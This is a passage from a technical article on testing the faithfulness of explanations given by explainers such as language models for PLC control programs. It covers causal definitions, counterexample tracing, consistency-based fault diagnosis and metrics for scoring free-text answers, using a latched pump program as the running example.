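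To tell the two trips apart, the model needs a variable that records whether a trip cleared anything, such as `Cleared := (Start OR Run) AND Trip`. This variable was false at scan 4. If the experimenter holds it at false and removes the trip at scan 3, the pump runs at scan 5, so the first trip is a cause under the 2015 definition and the second is not. It may be simpler to leave such traces out of a test, or to ask directly which scan cleared the latch.

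### Causes in counterexample traces

Experimenters also need interesting runs to ask about, and model checkers can supply them. A user states a property that the program should always satisfy. If the program can violate it, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a trace that leads to the violation.

Dantas and colleagues do this for ladder diagrams, a PLC language that resembles relay wiring, with a tool called ESBMC-PLC. It translates the diagram into a loop that performs one scan per pass and lets the inputs take any values on each pass. In one example, a motion sensor switches on a stairwell light and a timer keeps it on for 20 seconds. An engineer might first write the property that the light is on only if the sensor or a manual toggle is on. The tool refutes this with a trace of two scans, where the sensor is on in the first and off in the second, but the light stays on. The trace contains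 only the values, so the engineer still has to work out that the timer is responsible.

The same trace contains evidence of a real bug. Both push buttons come on in the first scan, and each is supposed to flip the toggle, yet the toggle is false at the end of the scan. One element of the diagram sets the toggle to true, and the next element reads the new value and resets the toggle to false, so the buttons can never turn the light on.

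Mistaking the order in which a program's lines run can also make the reference answers wrong. The benchmark that Dantas and colleagues used had labelled an interlock for a reversible motor as unsafe because a translator had produced a counterexample. That translator used each output's value from the previous scan, whereas the PLC uses the value that an earlier line has just computed. ESBMC-PLC proved the program safe, a second check through a different translator gave the same result, and the researchers corrected the label. Misreading the pump program in the same way would make Pump depend on the value of Run from the previous scan. Pressing Start at scan 5 would then not turn the pump on in that scan, and the list of causes would omit a correct one.

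You can know which inputs led to a failure without knowing which line of the program is at fault. Biallas, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Automatic Error Cause Localization of Faulty PLC Programs* that the faulty line can be anywhere in a counterexample trace, and that finding it by hand takes great effort if the trace is long. They present a technique that automatically finds possible causes in programs that run in scans.

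The pump example shows why inputs alone don't locate the error. Suppose a programmer forgets `AND NOT Trip` in the first line. A checker could show the problem with a single scan in which Start and Trip are true and the pump runs. Changing any one of the four inputs would have avoided the violation, since pressing Stop or filling the tank would also have kept the pump off. All four inputs are therefore but-for causes, even though the mistake is the condition missing from the program.

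People can disagree even about which line is faulty. Adding `AND NOT Trip` to the second line would also stop the pump from running during a trip, but the pump would then restart by itself once the trip cleared. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the programmer intended. An experimenter can resolve this by planting the error in a correct program, so that the faulty line is known.

In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues address the narrower question of which values in the trace make the property false. They apply an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and mark each cause with a red dot in the trace viewer of an IBM verification tool. If a property requires three signals to be true at all times and all three are false at the first step, correcting only one would still leave the property false. Their method still marks all three, because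 each would have determined whether the property failed at that step if the other two had been true.

Computing the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues therefore use a quick approximation that never misses a cause but sometimes adds a false one. It gave the exact set on three examples based on real specifications, but they also constructed a formula on which it marks one value too many. For programs the size of the pump, the exact computation is feasible and experimenters should use it, because a false cause in the reference answers would make a false explanation count as correct.

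The red dots relate the trace to the property but not to the program. For example, if the property is that the pump runs whenever the tank is not full, the recorded trace first violates it at scan 3, and the dots would fall on Pump and High at that scan. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the trip.

Oeritte covers both steps. It first finds the values that make the property false, then lets the user trace any of them back through the diagram. Ovsiannikova and colleagues tried it on a fictitious implementation of a nuclear reactor's protection system, with 32 function blocks and 375 variables. The property required the command that lowers the control rods to switch off when a safety criterion was satisfied and the operator pressed reset. In a three-step counterexample, the command stayed on. Tracing it back showed that the command at the last step did not depend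 on the reset at that step. As with the pump at scan 5, the cause was earlier, because values from previous steps had made a memory block lock itself on.

### Causes and changes

Ovsiannikova, Pakonen and Vyatkin (2021), in *Change-based causes in counterexample explanation for model checking*, report that showing every minimal cause could still crowd the diagrams with highlighting, including on values unrelated to the actual problem. They added a second kind of cause to the tool, which keeps only the values that changed since the previous step.

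This works well at scan 3 of the pump trace. Run changed from true to false because Trip changed from false to true, so the tool would identify the trip as the cause. But at scan 4 only High changed, so the tool would identify the full tank as the only cause, even though the pump was already off. At scan 5 it would identify no cause, since Run stayed false. The researchers had the same problem in practice. The most common failure in their nuclear projects was an output that should have changed and did not, and in some of these cases no relevant value had changed either. Their final version falls back on the original causes when no change is available.

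Mitsubishi Electric's *LLM-Based Program Analysis for Ladder Program* (2026) also starts by searching a PLC's log for signal changes. It then finds the parts of the program where a condition and a result changed together, and asks GPT-4o whether each part caused the change. On one small program for a machine that pushes objects forward, the method described the order of events correctly. GPT-4o had failed to do this when given only the program. The method would still be a poor source of reference answers, because it relies on a language model for the causal judgement.

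### Asking why A and not B

A *contrastive question* asks why one thing happened and not another. The pump can only be on or off, so the alternative is obvious. A robot usually has several alternatives, so the right answer depends on which one the questioner has in mind.

Love and colleagues answer causal questions about robots controlled by behaviour trees. In one of their examples, a robot runs a memory exercise and a caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of repeating the sequence. One possible answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

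Their software first builds a causal model from the tree. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for the status it returned, and each action node gets a third for the action it chose. Most of the links between variables come from the tree's structure. Whether a first child runs depends on its parent, and whether a later child runs depends on the status of the child before it. A parent's status depends on the statuses of its children.

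The researchers then add what they know about which variables in the robot's surroundings each leaf reads, which ones it changes, and how those variables affect each other. Whenever an action may change a variable, the model creates a new copy of that variable, just as Run at scan 2 and Run at scan 3 are separate variables in the pump model. This prevents loops in which a value would cause itself.

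To answer a question, the software restores the values recorded at the relevant time and discards every variable that can't affect the one the user asked about. It then tries each possible change to each remaining variable and keeps those that produce the alternative. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger sets, up to a chosen limit. It stops at the first size that gives an answer and returns every answer of that size.

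The correct answer to why an output occurred depends on which alternative the user asks about. For example, a condition node fails because a variable is false, and the user asks why it failed instead of succeeding. The software tries four changes. It rejects three because they prevent the node from running, which makes its status Invalid instead of Success. The fourth, setting the variable to true, makes the node succeed. If the user had asked why the node failed instead of being skipped, the three rejected changes would have been the correct answers.

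For the pump at scan 4, this search would find no single cause, so it would look for pairs. Because it also allows changes to stored values, it would return four pairs, each combining High at scan 4 with one of Trip at scan 3, Start at scan 4, Run at scan 3 or Run at scan 4. At scan 5 it would return six single causes: the three input values and Run at scans 3, 4 and 5. "Run was false" is true but shallow, and the user can still ask why Run was false. A test has to state whether it accepts such intermediate answers or expects the explainer to go back to the inputs.

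Love and colleagues checked their search by changing one starting variable, finding the first difference in behaviour and asking about it. The answers included the changed variable in all 687 random cases where behaviour differed and in all 196 such cases from the memory exercise. The language models they compared did not approach this *target recovery rate* of 100%. The result is reassuring about the software, but it was almost guaranteed. The two runs differed in one variable, so changing it back must restore the original behaviour, and a search that tries every change to a single variable will find it if the model is complete. The search also returned many other correct answers, up to 37 for one question, so recovering the changed variable doesn't show that an explanation is the only good one or the most useful.

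The model has to be complete, because a missing link between two variables removes correct answers, just as an undeclared effect of an action does. In one of the researchers' trees, an action can change a variable X_b, X_b determines X_d, and a later action's choice depends on X_d. If the researchers forget to declare that X_b affects X_d, the search can still return X_d as a reason for the later choice, but not X_b or anything that led to it. If they don't know which variables a leaf uses, they can include every possible link, which lets the search still find the correct answers but makes it much larger.

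The equivalent mistake with the pump would be to forget that Run keeps its value between scans. The search would then find only one input cause at scan 5, which is that nobody pressed Start. It would miss the trip, and an explainer that correctly named the trip would lose marks. Such errors are hard to notice because every answer the search does return may still be correct.

The method also assumes that the robot and its surroundings are deterministic, because it reruns parts of the tree and needs consistent results. A PLC program with recorded inputs and scan times meets that assumption more easily than a robot working with people.

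### Whether the definition decides the result

Someone could object that these methods don't find the true explanation at all. They find whatever their definitions tell them to find, and an explainer that loses marks under one definition might have passed under another. The pump gives the objection some force:

| Method | Why was the pump off at scan 5? | Why was it off at scan 4? |
|---|---|---|
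| Static slice | All four inputs | All four inputs |
| Dynamic slice | 16 of 20 input values | 13 of 20 input values |
| Slice narrowed by values | Trip at 3, Start at 4, Start at 5 | High at 4, Trip at 3, Start at 4 |
| But-for test | Trip at 3, Start at 4, Start at 5 | Nothing |
| 2005 definition | Trip at 3, Start at 4, Start at 5 | High at 4, Trip at 3, Start at 4 |
| 2015 definition | Trip at 3, Start at 4, Start at 5 | High at 4 with Trip at 3, or High at 4 with Start at 4 |
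| 2015 definition with defaults | Trip at 3 | High at 4 with Trip at 3 |
| Change-based causes | Nothing | High at 4 |

The table counts only input values as answers. For scan 4, the last five methods give five different results.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. His own work supports this, since he and Pearl published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and he revised it again in 2015. Each revision was partly a response to examples where the previous version gave odd answers.

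The experimenter can choose a definition of causation before seeing any explanations and put it into the question. "Which single change to the recorded inputs would have turned the pump on at scan 5?" has one correct list of answers, whichever theory of causation one holds. So does a question asking for the smallest sets of changes at scan 4. The wording has to be exact. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, found that earlier work on image classifiers claimed to use Halpern's definition of an explanation but did not quite do so. Since even specialists can drift from a published definition, a language model asked only "why" can hardly be expected to guess which one the marker has in mind.

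Fixing the definition of a cause makes the scoring fair, but the definition may not match what people want from an explanation, so it is worth scoring the same explanations under several definitions. If one explainer beats another under all of them, the choice of definition hardly matters. If the ranking changes, the experimenter has learned only that the two explainers differ in what they treat as a cause, not that one is more faithful.

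The definitions agree more than the table might suggest. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, and that anything the 2015 version counts as part of a cause is a cause under the two earlier ones. An explainer that names the trip at scan 5 is therefore right under any of them. The definitions disagree mostly about overdetermined cases, where several causes were each enough to produce the output. An experimenter who wants results that don't depend on the definition can build most of the test from questions like the one about scan 5 and report the overdetermined cases separately.

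## Working out the true diagnosis when a component has failed

So far, the pump's buttons, sensors and motor have all worked, and the only question has been which inputs led to an output. Engineers also need explanations when something is broken. Suppose an operator presses Start during scan 1, but the motor is not running at scan 2. Nobody has pressed Stop, the tank is not full, and the motor works and is not overloaded. According to the program, the pump should be running, so some equipment between the operator and the motor must have failed.

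The program can show which failures would account for what the operator saw, but not which of them occurred. *Consistency-based diagnosis* is the procedure for finding all of these failures. Reiter (1987) supplied its definitions and proofs in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987) described a working program in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* and tested it on digital circuits.

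Reiter contrasts this approach with diagnosis from experience, which relies on rules about which part usually fails in similar cases. A language model could make that kind of diagnosis from memory, without following the program.

### Conflicts and diagnoses

The theory needs three inputs. The *system description* (SD) states how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect. The *components* are a fixed list of parts that might fail. The *observations* (OBS) are what someone has seen or measured.

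The pump has five components: the start button, the stop button, the overload sensor, the level switch and the relay that powers the motor. A working start button makes Start true exactly while somebody presses it, and a working level switch makes High true exactly while the tank is full. The stop button and the overload sensor follow the same pattern. A working relay runs the motor exactly while Pump is on. The system description also includes the program's two lines, but the PLC is not on the list of components, so we assume it runs them correctly.

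A *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A *minimal diagnosis* is a smallest set of components whose failure would make the description consistent with the observations. Reiter writes AB(c) for "component c is abnormal" and ¬AB(c) for "component c is working", which gives these definitions:

```
C is a conflict if
  SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) for every c in C}  is inconsistent.

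D is a minimal diagnosis if
  SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in D}
           ∪ {¬AB(c) for every other c}  is consistent,
  and no smaller part of D has this property.
```

If all five pump components worked, Start would have set the latch at scan 1, nothing would have cleared it, and the motor would be running at scan 2. It isn't running, so the five together form a conflict. Dropping the assumption that a component works removes the contradiction, whichever of the five it is. For example, a broken level switch might report a full tank, and the program would then keep the pump off. This is therefore the only minimal conflict, meaning the only one that contains no smaller conflict.

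Every conflict must contain at least one broken component. Reiter proves that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one component from every conflict, and it is minimal if removing any component would make that untrue. The pump has a single conflict of five components, so it has five minimal diagnoses, each consisting of one of those components.

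Suppose the engineer now looks up what the program computed at scan 2:

| Log entry at scan 2 | Minimal conflict | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five components | Any one of the five |
| Pump = on | Relay | Relay |
| Pump = off | Start button, stop button, overload sensor, level switch | Any one of these four |
| Run = true, Pump = off | Level switch | Level switch |

With Pump on and the motor still, the relay cannot be working. The start button could be broken too, but the evidence can be explained without that. Reiter excludes such unnecessary faults on a principle of parsimony, because otherwise "everything is broken" would be an acceptable diagnosis of almost any fault.

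### From conflicts to diagnoses

The pump's single conflict makes the hitting-set step trivial. Both 1987 papers use a circuit with three multipliers and two adders, where the step takes more work:

```
M1: X = 3 × 2
M2: Y = 3 × 2
M3: Z = 3 × 2
A1: F = X + Y
A2: G = Y + Z
```

F and G should both be 12, but F is 10 and G is 12. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

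Another conflict is easier to miss because it involves the correct output, G. If M1 works, X is 6, and if A1 also works, an F of 10 means that Y is 4. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 also works, G would be 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict.

Reiter's algorithm finds the diagnoses without needing a complete list of conflicts in advance. It builds a tree and calls a theorem prover whenever it needs another conflict:

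1. Assume that every component works and ask the prover for a conflict. If there is none, there is nothing to diagnose.
2. Put the conflict at the top of the tree and draw one branch for each component in it.
3. At the end of each branch, treat the components along the path as broken and ask for a conflict among the rest. If there is none, the components on the path form a diagnosis. Otherwise, branch again on the new conflict.
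4. Go through the tree level by level, and close any branch whose path contains a diagnosis already found or repeats the components of another path.

If the prover returns a conflict that is part of an earlier one, the algorithm also deletes the branches for the extra components. On the circuit, it could proceed like this:

| Treated as broken | Conflict among the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M1, M2, A1 | Branch on all three |
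| A1 | None | Diagnosis {A1} |
| M1 | None | Diagnosis {M1} |
| M2 | M1, M3, A1, A2 | Branch on all four |
| M2 and A1 | Not needed | Closed, contains {A1} |
| M2 and M1 | Not needed | Closed, contains {M1} |
| M2 and A2 | None | Diagnosis {M2, A2} |
| M2 and M3 | None | Diagnosis {M2, M3} |

The circuit therefore has four minimal diagnoses. Finding them took six prover queries, whereas checking every possible set of broken components would have taken 32. The tree grows level by level, so single faults are found first, and an experimenter interested only in those can stop early. Reiter notes that people usually consider single faults more likely, since components tend to fail independently.

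Lists of diagnoses are easy to get wrong by hand. Reiter gives the four diagnoses correctly in one example, but a later example in the same paper has {A2, M3} where it should have {M2, A2}. {A2, M3} can't be a diagnosis, because M1, M2 and A1 would all be working and F would be 12. An experimenter should therefore not copy reference answers from the literature.

The circuit is also so well known that a language model may have memorised its diagnoses. *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, by Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues, still uses it as an illustration when asking language models to compute diagnoses. Changing one reading makes the textbook answer wrong. If G is 10 instead of 12, the conflicts are {M1, M2, A1} and {M2, M3, A2}. M2 is now the only single fault that explains both outputs, while A1 or M1 can explain them only in combination with another fault. An explainer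 that still blames A1 alone has either repeated the familiar answer or reasoned incorrectly.

### What another measurement does

An extra observation can replace every diagnosis on the list. In Reiter's example, measuring Y in the original circuit gives 5. Each of the four diagnoses implied that Y was either 6 or 4, so the measurement refutes them all. Four new diagnoses replace them, each with three broken components: M2, either M1 or A1 to explain F, and either M3 or A2 to explain G. A test that adds evidence in stages has to recompute the diagnoses each time, because only crossing out the refuted ones would leave none in this example.

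The method can also determine which measurement to take next. De Kleer and Williams's program starts from the probability that each component fails and picks the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured as *entropy*. For the circuit, it picks X, which separates the two single faults because X should be 4 if M1 is broken and 6 if A1 is broken.

If exactly one of the pump's five components has failed and all five are equally likely, checking Run is a better next step than the more obvious one, checking whether Pump is on. Run is true if the fault is in the relay or the level switch, and false if it is in either button or the overload sensor. Checking Run therefore splits the five possible faults into groups of two and three, while checking Pump splits them into groups of one and four. The expected remaining entropy is 1.35 bits after checking Run and 1.6 bits after checking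 Pump. An experimenter can use this calculation to grade an explainer's advice on what to check next as well, provided the question states the probabilities.

### Faults that come and go

A PLC does not quite fit the original method. De Kleer and Williams's program works only if no component's behaviour depends on the passage of time, which rules out flip-flops (electronic latches) and parts that fail intermittently. The pump's latch is easy to handle, because the PLC's program is part of the system description and each variable can be treated as a separate variable in each scan, as in the causal model. Reiter's theory also works with logics that describe change over time.

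Intermittent faults require more care. Suppose the motor runs at scan 2 and stands still at scan 3, although nobody has touched a button and neither the tank nor the motor has changed. If we assume that every component, broken or not, always responds to the same circumstances in the same way, the program must produce the same result in both scans, so no diagnosis fits the observations.

If components may change their behaviour between scans, the four single-fault diagnoses are the stop button, the overload sensor, the level switch and the relay. The start button is not among them, because the latch was already set and no longer depended on it. An explainer that names the start button as the fault has probably failed to account for the latch.

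According to de Kleer's *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults*, most diagnosis methods assume that faults are not intermittent. The paper extends existing methods to faults that come and go. A test with several scans should state whether such faults are possible, because the same evidence can allow four answers or none, depending on that assumption.

### Describing how parts break

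The pump's system description describes only how working components behave, so a broken start button may send any signal. De Kleer and Williams regard this as a strength, because nobody has to list in advance how each part might fail. But it also allows diagnoses that depend on a coincidence. For {M2, M3} to be the true fault in the circuit, M2 would have to produce 4 instead of 6 while M3 produced 8 instead of 6, so that the two errors cancelled out at G.

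A *fault model* states how a component behaves when it is broken. Reiter's example is a resistor, which when faulty is normally either open or shorted. Suppose the pump's start button can fail only by sticking in the pressed position. Start would then have been true at scan 1 whether or not the button worked, so a broken start button can't explain why the motor isn't running. The conflict shrinks to the other four components, and the list of diagnoses shrinks too.

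A diagnosis can be wrong if the list of possible failures is incomplete. For example, if the start button can also lose contact, someone using a list that omits this failure will rule out the button even though it may well be at fault. An experimenter who plants the faults knows how each part can fail, and should give the explainer the same information used to work out the reference answer.

The diagnosis also depends on the list of components. Reiter concedes that the theory cannot handle bridge faults (unintended connections between wires) because it needs a fixed list of the parts that might fail. In the pump, a loose wire between the PLC and the relay would stop the motor while the log showed Pump = on. The diagnosis would name the relay because the wire isn't on the list, and an explainer that suggested checking the wire would be marked down even though its advice was good. The question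 should therefore include the list of components, or a separate question should cover the wiring.

### Using diagnoses to mark explanations

For each set of observations, the method gives exactly which answers are admissible. If the explainer proposes a set of broken components that isn't a hitting set, it contradicts the evidence, however reasonable it sounds. If the proposed set contains a minimal diagnosis plus other components, the explainer has blamed more components than the evidence requires.

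The list can also be used to catch an explainer that settles on one fault when several remain possible. "The relay has failed" is consistent with everything the operator saw, but so are four other answers, and an engineer who believes it may replace a good relay. This is easy to test with two prompts that differ only in whether they include the log entry Pump = on. An explainer that confidently blames the relay in both cases is right when the entry is included, but has no grounds for its certainty without it.

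A diagnosis is consistent with the observations but is not necessarily the cause, and Reiter calls it a "conjecture". Suppose the experimenter jams the level switch so that High is always true, then tells the explainer only that the motor is stopped. An explainer that blames the level switch is right only by luck. A better answer would list all five suspects and suggest checking Run, which is as far as the evidence allows. Marking against the planted fault alone would reward the lucky guess and might penalise the better answer.

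The planted fault may not be among the minimal diagnoses. If the experimenter breaks both the level switch and the relay, either failure is enough to explain the idle motor, so the pair is not a minimal diagnosis. It therefore makes sense to keep both the planted fault and the computed diagnoses as reference answers, and to make clear which one the question is about. "What broke?" has a definite answer only if the evidence leaves one diagnosis and the experimenter knows there is no hidden second fault. By contrast, a but-for cause is what made the difference in a run whose details are all known.

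### Diagnosing the program itself

The same method can locate a bug in a program. The components are statements or expressions, and the observations are failing tests, each with its inputs and expected output. A tool can treat a statement as broken by replacing its result with an arbitrary value. If some choice of values makes the tests pass, the statement is a diagnosis.

When several tests fail, a tool has to combine their evidence correctly. Suppose one test gives the conflict {line 1, line 2} and another gives {line 3}. No single line explains both failures, so keeping only the diagnoses that the tests share would leave nothing. Taking the union of one diagnosis from each test avoids this but can produce redundant diagnoses. If both tests give the conflict {line 1, line 2}, the unions are line 1, line 2, and both lines together, even though either line alone explains both failures. *Consistency-based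 Software Fault Localization with Multiple Observations* (Graussam, 2024) describes this weakness in an earlier tool, SNIPER.

CFaults, by Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho (2024), avoids the problem by putting all the failing tests into one formula and searching for the largest set of statements that could be correct. It guarantees diagnoses that are minimal and consistent with every failing test. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) applies the tool to Boolean circuits as well as C programs, so CFaults is a good candidate for computing reference answers.

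The most recent work on the method, *Consistency-Based Software Diagnosis* (Sallinger, Graussam and colleagues, 2026), covers its accuracy, scalability and limitations. It was presented in July at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Sallinger's dissertation, *Rigorous Debugging Techniques for Software Systems* (2026), describes advances in accuracy and scalability. To improve accuracy, it requires every diagnosis to correspond to a repair that keeps memory access safe, even in programs with arrays and pointers. Without this condition, a tool could blame a line that can only be fixed unsafely, for example by writing outside an array. To improve scalability, the dissertation's tool borrows algorithms from hardware diagnosis, and it significantly outperforms existing tools on standard benchmarks.

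Graussam found that earlier studies all used the benchmark program TCAS but left out the versions with array faults, mostly without explanation. Some tools also missed the real fault, though SNIPER missed it far less often than BugAssist did.

Sallinger also reports fundamental limitations of consistency-based diagnosis for software. The version of the pump program with `AND NOT Trip` missing from the first line illustrates one way software is harder to diagnose than hardware. In one test, Start and Trip are both true at scan 1 and every input is false at scan 2, so the pump should stay off throughout. In another, only Start is true at scan 1 and every input is false at scan 2, so the pump should run.

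With the faulty first line, Run is true at scan 2 in both tests and the inputs are the same, so no new version of the second line that reads only Run and the current inputs could give the correct output in both. A tool that lets the second line take any value each time it runs still lists that line as a diagnosis, because it can set the value to "off" in one test and "on" in the other. An explainer that proposed repairing the second line using only Run and the current inputs would be wrong, even though it had named an admissible diagnosis. Running both tests on the proposed repair would reveal the mistake.

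### A circuit dataset and a diagnostic assistant

In *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024), researchers at Ben-Gurion University published a dataset based on digital circuits' truth tables, which list the outputs for each combination of inputs. They added anomalies generated from models of the circuits and used an algorithm to identify the features that influenced each anomaly. These features serve as the reference explanation. The researchers used the dataset to measure the correctness and robustness of common explanation methods that work with any model.

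The dataset saves an experimenter much of the work of building a test, but it would need adapting for questions about what has failed, because its reference explanations identify influential features, not necessarily broken components. In the pump example, the motor's lack of movement would be an important feature of the anomaly, but the motor is not at fault.

In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) of Argonne National Laboratory used a computed diagnosis to restrict what a language model says. Their diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, checks sensor readings against physical laws. For example, the heat one stream loses in a heat exchanger should match the heat the other gains. The difference between the two sides of such an equation is a *residual*. If it is clearly not zero, at least one of the sensors or components involved must be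 faulty, so each violated equation yields a conflict.

PRO-AID makes the diagnosis, and GPT-4 explains it to the operator. Software connecting them records which sensors and components each residual depends on and gives GPT-4 the relevant facts. Dave and colleagues tested the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. The operators added 10 °C to the readings of one thermocouple, TC 117, and about a minute later five residuals became active. PRO-AID identified the thermocouple as faulty, and GPT-4 named it correctly and listed the residuals and sensors involved.

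The conflicts alone would not have singled out TC 117. According to GPT-4's list, a flow meter called FT 103 is also involved in all five residuals, so it would remain a suspect under Reiter's definition. PRO-AID reaches a unique answer by ruling out every fault whose expected set of residuals differs from the set that was activated. This assumes that each fault always activates its own fixed set. De Kleer and Williams do not assume this, because a broken part may happen to behave correctly on the inputs it receives. A complete explanation of why only the thermocouple was to blame would have to mention PRO-AID's assumption.

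When given an operator's question about why the other faults had been ruled out, GPT-4 did give the fixed sets as the reason. It listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 as cleared and F6 as the fault found, but did not account for F5. Dave and colleagues report no accuracy score and describe no step that checks GPT-4's finished text against the diagnosis.

Such a check might have found problems in the answers about individual sensors. For TC 117, GPT-4 cited a rising standard deviation and falling spectral entropy (a measure of how evenly a signal's power is spread across frequencies) among the signs of a fault. For the healthy thermocouple TC 119, it reported the same two trends and said the readings were becoming less consistent, but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Both verdicts were correct, but a reader could not have told from those two trends which sensor was broken.

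## Putting the questions and scoring the answers

Once the reference answers exist, the experimenter has to decide what to put in the prompt, what to ask, and how to score the reply. Each decision changes what the score measures.

### What to put in the prompt

The prompt can contain the program, the trace, both or neither. The main condition should include both, because a wrong answer then means that the explainer misread something or reasoned badly. The experimenter also has to decide whether the trace includes stored variables. If the pump's trace has a column for Run, the explainer can simply read that Run became false at scan 3. Without that column, it has to work out Run's value scan by scan, which is a better test of whether it can follow the program.

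The program alone is enough to answer questions about all possible runs, such as whether the pump can ever run while Trip is true, but not to explain why the pump was off on a particular occasion. Providing only the trace tests whether an explainer can infer rules from behaviour, but the trace may be consistent with more than one set of rules. If a full tank also cleared the pump's latch, the five rows of the trace would be the same, but removing the trip would no longer turn the pump on at scan 5. It would be unfair to mark an explainer against causes it couldn't establish from the information it was given.

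When an explainer is given neither the program nor the trace, its score shows how well it can do on general knowledge alone. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* reports a similar condition, in which a language model explained classifiers without any tools for querying them. On three familiar datasets, this model scored 0.74, where a random explanation would score about 0.5, and no method that used tools scored higher. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, and the model without tools scored lower than the best method that used them.

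Giving a model more material doesn't always improve its explanations. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues found that explanations scored higher on average with a short prompt than with one that included the task's full documentation, although the smallest model, Llama 3.2, tended to be more correct with the documentation. Love and colleagues gave their language models the whole behaviour tree, a description of the robot's surroundings, the raw trace of the run and some correct explanations of other runs. The models often gave the wrong value for a variable, probably because the trace was so long. A long trace tests a model's ability to look things up as well as to reason, so it makes sense to ask the same question with traces of different lengths.

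### The form of the question

A "why" question tests whether the explainer can pick out the causes. "Why not" questions do the same for events that failed to happen.

A "what if" question is about the result of a specific change. For example, if Trip had been false at scan 3 and every other input had stayed as recorded, would the pump have been on at scan 5? Software can easily mark the one-word answer, but a guess has an even chance of being right, and the question reveals which variable might matter.

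"Which component has failed?" tests whether an explainer keeps every suspect that the evidence allows.

Asking "why" and "what if" about the same case is useful because the answers can conflict. An explainer might blame the full tank for the pump being off at scan 5, then correctly predict that an empty tank would have made no difference. It can evidently simulate the program, but it didn't use that ability in its explanation. Gross and Spieker, whose question types range from judging one state to ranking actions, warn that scores can also shift when the same environment is described in different words.

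### Free text or a fixed format

Gross and Spieker required answers in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. Their software could then compare each answer with the model checker's result. It accepted either order when two actions were equally good. For the pump, a fixed format might be a list of input names and scan numbers.

A fixed format makes marking exact, but it also shows the explainer what kind of answer to look for. An explainer that has to fill in a scan number may think about timing when it otherwise wouldn't. The format can also cause failures unrelated to faithfulness. In 200 runs, Love and colleagues got one unusable reply from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 when they asked for a single reason, and 17 when they asked for several full explanations in a formal notation. For another model, phi4, the number of unusable replies fell from six to one.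 Format errors should be counted separately, because an unreadable answer is not necessarily false.

In practice, an engineer would read a free-text explanation, so a test should include one. One option is to ask the explainer for free text first and a list of causes afterwards. If the list is right and the prose is wrong, the explainer could identify the causes but failed to convey them in its explanation.

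### Breaking an answer into claims

To score a free-text answer, somebody has to turn it into statements that software can check. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* does something similar to improve explanations before a user sees them. A language model splits its draft explanation into small claims, tests the doubtful ones by running the system being explained on edited inputs, and labels each tested claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

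For a controller, a claim needs a variable, a value, a time and a causal role. Suppose an explainer answers the question about scan 5 with "the tank was full, and the trip at scan 3 dropped the latch". That sentence contains three claims:

| Words | Variable | Value | Time | Role | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the tank was full" | High | true | Not stated | Cause of the pump being off | False |
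| "the trip at scan 3" | Trip | true | Scan 3 | Cause of the pump being off | True |
| "dropped the latch" | Run | false | Scan 3 | Result of the trip | True |

The first claim doesn't include a time. High was true only at scan 4, so a generous marker would assume that the explainer meant scan 4 and mark the value correct but the role wrong. A marker who assumed scan 5 would mark both wrong. The marking rules should settle such cases before anyone reads the answers.

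Searching the text for variable names would not be enough, because a correct answer can mention the same variable as the faulty one, as in "The tank was full at scan 4, but that made no difference."

### Precision, recall and target recovery

DFKI's catalogue lists precision and recall among the ways to compare an explanation with the features that influenced a white-box model. When an answer names causes, *precision* is the share of those causes that are on the reference list, and *recall* is the share of the reference list that the answer names. *F1* combines the two and is high only if both are high.

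The reference list for scan 5 has three input causes: Trip at scan 3, Start at scan 4 and Start at scan 5. The answer names two inputs as causes, and one of them is right. The claim about the latch concerns a stored variable, so it needs a separate score if the test counts only inputs.

```
precision = 1/2
recall    = 1/3
F1        = 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4
```

The *target recovery rate* is the share of cases in which the explanation names the variable the experimenter changed. If the experimenter made this case by setting Trip to true at scan 3 of a run without a trip, the answer names the target and scores a full 1. Love and colleagues would have asked why the pump stopped at scan 3, where the two runs first differ. A question about scan 5 is harder to answer because the cause is two scans earlier.

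Here are the scores for some other answers to the same question:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Target recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip at scan 3, and nobody has pressed Start since | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody pressed Start at scan 4 or 5 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The trip at scan 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The tank was full, and the trip at scan 3 dropped the latch | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1 |
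| All 20 input values | 3/20 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| The tank was full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores differ because they measure different mistakes. Precision drops when an answer includes a false cause, and recall drops when it omits a true one. Target recovery measures neither, so an explainer can raise it by naming more variables. When Love and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for several explanations instead of one reason, its target recovery rate rose from 0.45 to 0.53, but the share of its reasons that named a correct variable fell from 0.59 to 0.53.

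Target recovery is still useful because it requires only a record of what the experimenter changed, not a complete list of causes. But evaluators should either report it alongside precision or allow the explainer only one answer.

### Should an explanation lose marks for leaving causes out?

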